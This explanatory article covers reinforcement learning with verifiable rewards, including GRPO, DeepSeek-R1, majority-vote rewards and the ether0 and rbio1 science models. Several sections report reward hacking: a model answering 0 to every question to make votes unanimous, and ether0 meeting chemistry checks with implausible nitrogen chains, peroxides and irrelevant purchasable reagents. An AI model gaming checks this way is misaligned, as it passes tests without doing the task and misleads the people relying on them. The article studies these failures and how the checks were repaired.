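Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning the model developed by itself. However, they report that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had probably seen similar reasoning before its reinforcement learning began.

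### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm behind both models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then maximises

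J = average over the group of min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Raising J makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function limits how much one update can gain from a single answer. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising the probability of an answer with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't increase J further. The last term penalises the model π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, as in RLHF.

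Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433:

- Right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73
- Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the right answer and weakly away from each wrong one. The advantage is larger when right answers are rarer, and a single right answer among 16 would have an advantage of about 3.9.

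If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

The older algorithm PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, usually about as large as the language model. This is hard in long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on a mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation and is easier to run.

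### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages. The table shows accuracy on AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFEval (following instructions), and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (general assistance).

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
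|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Automatic checks, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

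The partly trained model wrote about 600,000 of the examples for the second round of SFT, all of them reasoning solutions filtered for correctness. The last stage hardly changed the mathematics score but greatly improved general assistance. R1's science score remained below R1-Zero's. On its release, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME, though newer models have long since overtaken both.

R1 also depended on other kinds of automated alignment. Its helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. Checking whether an answer about chemistry is correct does not show whether the model should have given it. The safety reward model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer marked safe or unsafe. Guo and colleagues rated the finished model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

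### Checking answers and checking steps

R1's checks are outcome verifiers, which judge only the final answer, rather than process verifiers, which judge each step. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided trained reward models of either kind because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them in long runs, and because retraining them would have taken more compute.

Checking only the outcome leaves the quality of the reasoning uncertain. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures two properties of the reasoning. It cuts the reasoning short at various points to see how far the model's answer depends on it, and it gives the reasoning to a second model to see whether the reasoning clearly supports one answer. The paper finds that rewarding the outcome alone ensures neither property, and it experiments with rewarding both directly.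 People who oversee a model by reading its reasoning need that reasoning to have produced the answer.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine. A proof has no single final value to check. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid this difficulty by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had that month released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

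### From neglected source to standard method

In 2024, Cao and colleagues wrote that the effective use of environment feedback "urgently needs further exploration". They discussed verifiers separately, under model feedback. Within a year, the field had changed considerably. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher called R1 "quite influential" and linked it to almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models so far in 2025. A 2025 tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML had a whole part on "Alignment with Verifiers". In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described verifiable rewards as the dominant approach to training reasoning models after pretraining.

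Much of this work used mathematics and code, where checks already existed. Cao and colleagues also counted simulated societies and robots in simulated rooms as environments, but these lack such simple tests of success. Even in software, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on realistic engineering tasks because each evaluation took too long.

### Rewards from majority votes

When the correct answer is unknown, the model's most common answer can be used instead. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the attempts that agreed with it. They trained on the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although some other models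 improved there.

The AIME result is surprising because at first the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. When wrong answers are scattered widely enough, most rewards are right even if the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7 and ten attempts give 3, 3, 3, 7, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 14. The most common answer is 3, so the three 3s are wrongly rewarded and the 7 wrongly gets nothing. The other six attempts match neither number, so they correctly get nothing.

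The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of it comes from wrong attempts correctly given a reward of zero. In the example, every attempt that earns a reward is wrong, so training on that question makes the mistake more likely. The method depends on the model getting enough other questions right for the improvement to carry over.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show when voting fails in the simplest case, a question with two possible answers. Let p be the probability that one attempt is right and m the number of attempts. The probability that the vote differs from the model's more likely answer is at most

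e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

More attempts therefore make the vote more likely to pick the answer the model is most likely to give. If p is 60%, a vote over 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time, but if p is 40%, it is right only about 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the vote is close, but they point out that nothing inside the model reveals a mistake that most attempts share.

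Training then strengthens the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding the majority answer drives its probability towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. Longer runs in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) produced an extreme form of reward hacking, although Zuo and colleagues had suggested that majority votes reduce it. The model's reward jumped while its accuracy on other questions collapsed, because it had learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones.

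*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. A model was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a certain concentration. It correctly calculated 68.4 g, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to every question, which made every vote unanimous and earned the full reward.

Newer methods check for warning signs, such as right answers disappearing from the vote, or require answers to agree across differently worded versions of a question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which reviews these safeguards, concludes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers and offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

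### New ability or greater reliability

The most disputed question about verifiable rewards is whether they teach a model to solve new problems or make it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. In 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers the second to zero, its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

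Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could already have produced them.

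Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school maths problems that a base model rarely got right, at least one of its attempts was a sound solution. They also found that distillation did expand what a model could solve. A small model trained on R1's answers beat its base model at every k, presumably because those answers contained reasoning that the small model would not have found alone.

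*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest evidence on the other side. It tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a family of artificial programming puzzles, and the model solved none of them in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved every test puzzle. The paper also cites an earlier project, ProRL, in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities on letter puzzles it had initially done badly on.

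*MATH-Beyond* (2025) repeated the test with mathematics problems that the base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of them. Models distilled from a stronger teacher did better, so the base models could evidently learn the necessary reasoning. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning fell short because the models never produced that reasoning in their own attempts.

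Later replies narrow the disagreement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model produces no right answers to problems just beyond its ability, and so gets no training signal from them, unless it has some other help. A sequence of easier problems can provide that help.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement in the paper's experiments came from learning the answer format. But 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, which the paper counts as a modest real gain in reasoning.

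On this evidence, ordinary training with verifiable rewards mostly makes existing ability more reliable, and new ability appears when training leads the model towards it in stages. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs by current standards. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment would change the result.

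### Reward hacking and capability

A more capable model can find gaps in a check that a weaker one would miss. Ji and colleagues cite evidence consistent with this, although Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation began at about the same point in a larger and a smaller language model.

When Guo and colleagues trained against their helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They expect any reward assigned by a model to become easier to exploit as training continues.

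Automatic checks resist this better, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an input that nobody tested. For some of its programming data, DeepSeek had a language model write candidate tests, removed those that correct programs failed, and kept tests that exposed programs known to be faulty. These tests catch familiar mistakes, but a stronger model may make new ones, so developers have to keep improving the tests.

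### What a field needs

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek team, *Nature*, 2025) attributes the method's success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. In a specialised field, a reliable verifier is usually the hardest of these to obtain.

The checks have to be practical to repeat millions of times. A program can compare five million answers with their references, but no laboratory could run an experiment for each one. For some chemistry questions, software can directly test the relevant properties of an answer (see the section on ether0). Where no exact check exists, a soft verifier can return a probability instead (see the section on rbio1).

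The checks must also be hard to pass without correct reasoning. All of R1's science questions were multiple choice, and nearly half were about chemistry. With four options, 16 random guesses earn about four rewards, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses. Answers are much harder to guess when they must be a specific molecule or number.

Finally, the model has to succeed sometimes. If it answers a question correctly 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 will. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially rare when a model has had little exposure to a field. Developers may first have to teach it the field's notation and basic methods through SFT, or start with questions it can sometimes answer.

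## ether0: automatic checks in chemistry

ether0 is a reasoning model that answers chemistry questions with molecules. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, released it in June 2025 and made its weights public. It has 24 billion parameters and, like DeepSeek-R1, learned mainly from verifiable rewards. Nearly all of its training concerned alignment in the broad sense of doing a task correctly, and FutureHouse added safety training at the end.

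The best general models already beat human experts on chemistry tests but struggled to count the oxygen atoms in a molecule, according to the release announcement, *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025). FutureHouse suspected that a modest amount of reinforcement learning would get a model to apply what it had learned about chemistry to actual molecules. Solutions to many chemistry problems are also easier to check than to find. For example, a laboratory can measure how well a compound dissolves, but designing a compound with a particular solubility is much harder.

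Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe a training set of 640,730 problems in 375 tasks. The conference version gives 577,790 problems.

### Molecules as text

A language model works with text, so ether0 represents molecules in a text notation called SMILES. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is written CC(=O)O. Each letter stands for an atom, the brackets enclose a side branch and the equals sign marks a double bond. SMILES usually leaves out hydrogen atoms because software can work out how many are attached to each of the other atoms.

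One molecule can have several SMILES strings. For example, CC(=O)O and OC(=O)C both represent acetic acid, written from opposite ends. A program therefore has to convert two answers to a standard form before comparing them. ether0 used RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, for most of this work.

### Three kinds of check

FutureHouse's checks fall into three groups.

| Check | Example of a task | Problems | Main weakness |
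|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | Propose a molecule with a given formula | about 433,000 | An absurd molecule can meet the stated condition |
| Trained predictor | Change a molecule to make it more soluble | about 183,000 | The predictor can be wrong |
| Multiple choice, with answers from experiments | Pick the molecule that enters the brain from the blood | about 16,000 | The model can guess, and data are scarce |

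These counts are sums over the individual tasks and fall about 9,000 short of the stated total. Multiple-choice questions make up 364 of the 375 tasks, including 180 on scent, but only about 2.5% of the problems. The number of tasks therefore makes the training sound broader than it was.

Exact programs check answers to tasks such as translating a systematic chemical name into SMILES or predicting the main product of a reaction. Some tasks have many right answers. For example, if a question asks for a molecule with the formula C₂H₄O₂, the program accepts either acetic acid or glycolaldehyde, a simple sugar-like molecule written OCC=O.

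One of the programs accepts answers that are nearly right. In the elucidation task, the model receives a formula and the organism in which chemists found the compound, and has to work out the structure. This information rarely settles the matter, so Narayanan and colleagues accept any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the true one:

similarity = features in both molecules / features in either molecule

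The features are small groups of neighbouring atoms. If two molecules have 40 features each and share 34, their similarity is 34/46, or about 0.74, and the model would get the full reward for the wrong structure.

The checks use trained predictors where a program cannot calculate the answer. For solubility, a neural network called KDESol estimates logS, the logarithm of the amount that dissolves in water, so a rise of 1 means ten times as much dissolves. In retrosynthesis, the model proposes a reaction to produce a given molecule. Another neural network, Molecular Transformer, then predicts the reaction's product, which must match the target molecule.

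Molecular Transformer was right only 64.1% of the time on FutureHouse's test of reaction prediction. Its error rate on the retrosynthesis problems may be different, but it presumably approves some reactions that would fail and rejects some that would work. ether0 eventually beat it on the reaction prediction test, so for retrosynthesis ether0 learned from a checker that was worse at predicting reactions than ether0 became.

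Multiple-choice questions cover properties that no software predicts accurately, such as toxicity and scent. The right answer comes from an experiment, and the wrong options are often molecules with similar structures, which makes them harder to rule out. For most types of question, the team kept molecules from the training questions out of the test.

The multiple-choice answers and the recorded reactions come from physical experiments, but the solubility estimates come from a predictor. Narayanan and colleagues generated the retrosynthesis targets by applying standard reaction templates to purchasable ingredients. They nevertheless describe all their questions and answers as based on physical experiments.

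### Learning from wrong answers

FutureHouse started from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, an open chat model, and first trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about molecules. DeepSeek-R1 answered a selection of the training problems. The team discarded any reasoning trace that did not end in valid chemical notation, and another language model screened out incomplete or irrelevant reasoning. The Mistral model then shortened the remaining traces, because long ones had slowed down early experiments without improving accuracy. The final SFT dataset contained 14,021 traces.

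Many of the remaining traces ended in a wrong answer. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many of the tasks, so a filter for correctness would have removed nearly all the traces for those tasks. The traces were needed mainly to teach the model to reason before answering and to finish with a molecule in SMILES, and earlier research had suggested that even inaccurate reasoning could do this. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only answers that passed the checks.

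### Specialists and their merger

The tasks differed widely in difficulty, so FutureHouse first trained separate specialists on related groups of problems. One learned all the multiple-choice questions, and another learned three tasks involving molecular formulas. Narayanan and colleagues count seven specialists, although their list of training settings has eight entries. FutureHouse trained the specialists with GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek also used. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and passed its check. Only the formula specialist could earn a reward of 0.5, for a molecule that had the right formula but missed another condition.

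Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward, and such problems could make up 90% of a batch. Replacing them with new ones until the batch was full would have taken about ten times as many attempts. FutureHouse instead kept a store of problems on which the model had recently had mixed results, and drew part of each batch from it. In a comparison on reaction prediction, accuracy rose faster with the store, and the share of useful problems stayed above 40%, whereas it eventually fell to nearly 20% without the store.

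The team then merged the specialists into one model through distillation. They collected correct answers from throughout the specialists' training, filtered them and kept at most two per problem, which left 186,010 examples. They then fine-tuned the original Mistral model on these examples and the earlier traces. The merged model was worse than the specialists at some tasks, including changing solubility and placing functional groups (small sets of atoms that give a molecule characteristic behaviour).

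A final round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks repaired this damage. It ran for four days on 384 graphics processors, and the finished model matched or beat each specialist on that specialist's task. Another language model had reworded three quarters of the problems, adding irrelevant details to half of those, so that ether0 would not depend on one phrasing.

Two observations from this training bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. In an early experiment without SFT, a model went from giving no correct answers in retrosynthesis to giving them regularly. The announcement describes a task on which accuracy stayed at zero for 100 training steps before the model got a few answers right and began to improve. Narayanan and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can learn tasks that were absent from its pretraining. It does show that a model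 can improve from a very low starting score. But the model had to produce a correct answer before training could reinforce it, so the ability may already have been present at a rate too low to notice.

### Results against models and people

ether0 outscored every other model in the comparison on all the open-answer tasks, where the model has to write a molecule itself. The competitors included general models such as o1 and Claude, and two specialised ones, ChemDFM and TxGemma. All of them date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the result says little about how ether0 would compare with the general models of late 2026.

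Molecular Transformer, an established specialist model, was also available as a comparison for reaction prediction. It learned only from reactions and has no general knowledge of language.

| Model | Reactions used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ether0 | 46,000 | 70% |
| Molecular Transformer | nearly 480,000, from patents | 64.1% |
| Molecular Transformer, retrained on FutureHouse's data | about 60,000 | 30% at most |

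The last row is the fairest comparison of what each model learns from the same reactions, and ether0 passed 30% after training on only a tenth of the data. However, ether0 started from a base model with 24 billion parameters that had already been trained on chemistry text, while the retrained Molecular Transformer was trained from scratch. The published Molecular Transformer had a different disadvantage because it was trained on reactions from patents, which FutureHouse had tried to remove from its own data. The result shows that starting from a pretrained language model can greatly reduce the amount of laboratory data needed, but not that it reduces computation.

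ether0 did less well on multiple-choice questions, getting 50.1% right, slightly below o1's 52.2%. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is because there were far fewer of these questions and each had one fixed answer that the model could memorise, whereas an open question often allows many answers and encourages it to explore. With one labelled example in the prompt, ether0 overtook all the general models in the test. The example was one of the question's wrong options, which the team removed from the choices both with and without the example so that guessing was equally likely to succeed.

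ether0 also beat human experts. Four chemists, three with doctorates and one working towards one, each answered 200 questions at $10 apiece. They could use ChemDraw to turn SMILES into drawings, but could not search the internet or look up compounds in PubChem, a public database. The team dropped questions that the chemists considered impossible without other tools, which probably helped the human score. Still, chemists at work would normally use software to count atoms or to convert a name into a structure. The comparison shows that ether0 is better than people at doing these things unaided, and leaves open how it compares with a chemist at an ordinary desk.

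The model card, *ether0*, reports separate results for the released weights on a benchmark with 25 questions per task. Each question changes a task's score by four percentage points, so small differences on one task mean little.

### What the reasoning contributed

To find out whether reasoning helped, FutureHouse trained a second model on the same distillation examples with the reasoning removed. The reasoning model did better on most tasks. The gain was large for molecular formulas and functional groups, where the model learned to check its work and backtrack more often. It was smaller for reaction prediction, and there was no clear gain for solubility or for completing a partial SMILES string.

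ether0's reasoning became stranger as its accuracy rose. The rewards depended only on the final answer, so the model could mix languages or invent words in its reasoning. One such word, "reductamol", appeared around step 50 of one run and then became common. Chemists who rated the reasoning found it generally coherent, but Narayanan and colleagues report that some found it too alien to be useful and that it became more alien with longer training.

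The team tried to limit this by having GPT-4.1 grade the specialists' reasoning before the merger. Removing the worst examples raised test scores by a few percentage points. The grader also removed reasoning that contained Arabic characters, after which the model began using Cyrillic ones. A simple text filter then removed reasoning in other alphabets, so the final round at least started from English.

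### Reward hacking

Andrew White, a chemist and co-founder of FutureHouse, described the problems with the rewards in Latent Space's podcast interview *Automating Science* (2026). The team had thought that a question such as "make a molecule with three nitrogens, two oxygens and ten hydrogens" would be safe from reward hacking, because a program can count the atoms and check that each has an allowed number of bonds.

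The model met these conditions by putting the nitrogen atoms in a row. Such chains become less stable as they get longer, and White kept telling his colleagues that the six-nitrogen compounds the model proposed were impossible. A colleague then sent him a report in *Nature* that chemists had just made one, with great difficulty. Even so, White thought the model "was just reward hacking" rather than showing hidden insight.

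Narayanan and colleagues first tried to fix the problem with hand-written rules, trained models and a standard score for drug-likeness. They report that the model got past all of these checks, for example by inserting peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, to reach the required oxygen count.

The lasting fix was to compare each answer with known chemistry. The team cut molecules that chemists had already made into rings and small fragments, each fragment consisting of an atom and everything within two bonds of it. It stored these pieces in a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether an item is on a list, with a small chance of a false match. An answer now passed only if all its pieces were in the index. This check blocks most nonsense, but it also rejects sound molecules that contain a new ring or fragment, and it can accept a molecule that nobody could make if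 its pieces are all familiar.

Even with this check, the model overused nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but unwelcome in most drugs. The team removed answers containing them from much of the distillation data and, in the last 50 steps of training, gave a bonus to correct molecules without them.

Retrosynthesis took longer to repair. A typical prompt, which Mukherjee, in *links for july*, quotes, asks for a "commercially feasible one-step route" to a molecule. White told Latent Space how the model exploited each version of the rule about ingredients:

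| Rule | What the model did |
|---|---|
| No requirement that ingredients be on sale | Removed one atom from the target, proposed buying what was left, and added the atom back |
| At least one ingredient must be on sale | Added nitrogen gas, which is on sale but took no part in the reaction |
| An ingredient on sale must take part | Added an acid, which is on sale and moved a single atom |
| Every ingredient must be on sale | FutureHouse kept this rule |

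The team avoided the strictest rule at first because chemists sometimes order custom-made ingredients. It also couldn't simply treat nitrogen as a mistake, because chemists often work under nitrogen to keep air out. A retrosynthesis question on a Stanford AIMS Lab page lists nitrogen as the reagent for a reaction whose product contains no nitrogen. To apply the final rule quickly enough, White built a second Bloom filter from suppliers' catalogues.

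Some failures came from the data rather than the rule. In one case, the team had accidentally sorted the ingredients alphabetically in the training questions but not in the test questions. The model relied on this order, so it failed the test. The team at first suspected the algorithm or its settings.

All of these answers satisfied the rule as written. This rarely happens with mathematics problems that have a known solution, because the rule and the purpose are almost the same. In chemistry, the team wanted a reaction that somebody could sensibly carry out, and each rule captured only part of that. Only someone who knew chemistry could spot the failures. Many of the team were computer scientists, and most of them would have seen a six-nitrogen molecule with the correct formula as progress. Automatic checks saved FutureHouse from labelling hundreds of thousands of answers, but a chemist still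 had to read some of them.

### Loss of general abilities

Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0's training removed the original Mistral model's general ability to chat and follow instructions, including its ability to hold conversations of more than one turn. The original model could also call software tools, which chemists use constantly when designing molecules, but ether0's training did not include them.

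ether0 handles only a narrow range of tasks, even within chemistry. According to the model card, every answer has to be a molecule, so a user can ask for a molecule with a pKa (a measure of acidity) of 9.2 but not for the pKa of a given molecule. The model has poor textbook knowledge and often confuses the amino acids lysine and glutamic acid when a question uses their names, but it should reason about them correctly when given their SMILES strings, which represent molecular structures as text. The team does not expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures.

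The training did not reward conversation and did little to preserve the model's earlier abilities. FutureHouse set a low GRPO penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reference was also a version of the model already trained on chemistry traces, so the penalty did not pull ether0 back towards the original assistant.

DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on general examples, suggests that this loss is avoidable. FutureHouse took an easier route and made ether0 available as a tool for Phoenix, its chemistry agent. A general model can then handle the conversation and pass on questions that need a molecule as the answer. This works as long as the general model correctly identifies those questions and detects wrong answers.

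### Safety training

ether0's training included 5,687 multiple-choice questions under the heading of safety, but these were about the hazards of chemicals. They taught the model to tell a carcinogen from a harmless compound and did not teach it to refuse anything. Such knowledge can help a chemist make a drug less toxic. The model card acknowledges that it also allows the model to adjust toxicity in general.

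FutureHouse therefore trained the finished model to refuse requests involving compounds on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the international ban on these weapons. It also trained the model to refuse common malicious requests, such as those about explosives and poisons. Narayanan and colleagues write that the model will "generally" refuse to design internationally controlled molecules, and that they tested the open weights for wider risks.

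This was safety alignment in the narrow sense, and FutureHouse added it after the model had learned chemistry. The paper's main results come from before this stage. The model card gives no refusal rates and doesn't mention Schedule 3, which covers controlled chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

FutureHouse considers the remaining risk low because the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds are mostly public already, and because ether0 offers little help with practical work such as purification or scaling up production. The second reason is stronger, since a structure alone is of limited use. The first applies only to known compounds, whereas ether0 is meant to propose molecules that the user does not already have.

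### Chemistry training before reinforcement learning

FutureHouse found that a general model needed no extra pretraining in chemistry, but later work has qualified this finding. Many general models cannot reliably write valid SMILES, and when developers apply reinforcement learning to them directly, the models produce correct answers only on the simpler problems.

Some developers have therefore gone back to pretraining on chemical text, then SFT on worked answers, and then automatic checks. ether0 may have managed without the pretraining because its base model was unusually suitable. FutureHouse says the Mistral model had worked well for the company in chemistry, and R1's traces had already given the model practice in answering with SMILES.

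Unsound reactions also remain a problem in retrosynthesis. A reaction can use only purchasable ingredients and pass a trained predictor's check, yet fail in the lab. One remedy is to require each proposed reaction to pass checks by several predictors that work in different ways. However, predictors trained on the same published reactions may still share some mistakes.

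## rbio1: predictive models as checkers in biology

rbio1 is a reasoning model that predicts whether suppressing one gene will change the activity of another. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation in California, released it in 2025. Some versions of rbio1 learned from the predictions of another biological model instead of from experiments. This is alignment in the broad sense of answering correctly. On safety, the release announcement, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Reasoning with cells*, mentions only the challenge of keeping the model from answering questions outside its expertise.

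A typical question is whether a knockdown of the gene AARS in the liver cancer cell line HepG2 is likely to change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. A knockdown sharply reduces a gene's activity. Software can count the atoms in a molecule, but no known set of rules gives a cell's response to a knockdown, so a laboratory has to suppress the gene and measure the activity of the others. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and the results vary between cell types. One measurement is enough to score any number of attempts at the same question, but a model that learns only from experiments can train only on questions that somebody has already tested.

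### Three sources of reward

Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, in *rbio1*, trained versions of the model with three kinds of verifier:

- **Experimental results.** A program compares the model's answer with a recorded measurement. This is a hard verifier, since the answer is either right or wrong.
- **A predictive model.** A neural network estimates the probability that the knockdown changes the second gene's activity. This is a soft verifier.
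- **The Gene Ontology.** This knowledge base records what genes do and where in the cell they act. The reward measures how well the model's text matches these records, or how probable the model finds the recorded facts.

The predictive model in the main experiment had only two layers and 64 hidden units. It was trained on experimental results, so rbio1 still depended on laboratory data, but it could also score questions that nobody had tested. The method resembles AI feedback, except that the scores come from a model of cells that cannot process rbio1's reasoning.

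### A "no" answer under each reward

Suppose an experiment shows that suppressing AARS does not change ATAD2B. The hard verifier gives "no" a reward of 1 and "yes" a reward of 0, so a correct "no" gets the same reward as a correct "yes" on another question.

Now suppose there is no experiment and the predictive model puts the probability of a change at 80%. The paper's main formula sets the reward equal to this probability. Read literally, it gives both "yes" and "no" 0.8, and the model learns nothing about which is better. The paper's pseudocode combines the probability with the answer, but it does not define the function that does so. The announcement says that rewards were proportional to the likelihood that the answer was correct. The natural reading is therefore that "yes" earns p and "no" earns 1 − p:

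| Answer | Hard reward (the experiment found no change) | Soft reward (the predictor gives an 80% chance of change) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| No | 1 | 0.2 |
| No clear answer | 0 | 0 |

In this example the predictor is wrong, and the soft reward teaches the model the wrong answer.

A soft reward should have less effect on training when the predictor is unsure, but GRPO removes much of this benefit because it rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. If three attempts say "yes" and one says "no", the advantages are 0.58 for each "yes" and −1.73 for the "no", whether the predictor's probability for "yes" is 80% or 55%. The size of the probability matters only because rbio1 also earned smaller rewards for correct formatting and for mentioning relevant terms such as gene names. Istrate and colleagues usually gave the verifier's reward double weight, so the rewards for "yes"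 and "no" differ by 1.2 points at 80% but only 0.2 at 55%. A formatting mistake can therefore outweigh an uncertain prediction.

### Results on PerturbQA

PerturbQA is a set of questions based on knockdown experiments in four human cell lines. Istrate and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. In the main test, the predictive model learned from experiments on three lines and predicted the results for the fourth. The language model then trained on those predictions, so it needed no experiments on the fourth line.

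It found more of the true effects than versions trained directly on experimental results, and was about as good at recognising when nothing changed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true effects found with the share of "yes" answers that are right, was slightly lower. Istrate and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because a missed effect is worse for a laboratory than an occasional false alarm.

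Holding out a cell line was a fairly mild test. When the team withheld one from the version trained on experiments, accuracy typically fell by only two to four percentage points. The four lines evidently have a lot in common.

A separate comparison gives exact scores for models trained on the full data. It includes GEARS, a specialised predictor, and SUMMER, which supplies a language model with retrieved experimental results and background knowledge. The scores imply that about 14% of the test questions involve a true effect, so the table converts each model's error rates into counts for 1,000 questions, 140 of them with a true effect.

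| Model | True effects found (of 140) | False alarms (of 860) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 74 | 417 | 0.231 |
| GEARS | 25 | 3 | 0.296 |
| SUMMER | 88 | 24 | 0.695 |
| rbio1, predictive model | 113 | 84 | 0.669 |
| rbio1, experiments | 116 | 52 | 0.750 |
| rbio1, predictive model, step-by-step prompt | 122 | 81 | 0.714 |
| rbio1, experiments, step-by-step prompt | 122 | 49 | 0.786 |

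With the ordinary prompt, the version trained on predictions finds 25 more true effects than SUMMER but produces 60 more false alarms, so its accuracy is lower, at about 89% against 92%. Answering "no" every time would score 86%, so accuracy is not very informative here. A laboratory that could test only a few candidates might prefer SUMMER, because about 78% of its "yes" answers are right, compared with 57% for this version of rbio1.

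According to the announcement, rbio1 trained on predictions matched the version trained on experiments when it reasoned step by step. Given the same prompt, the two versions found about as many real effects, but the one trained on predictions produced many more false positives.

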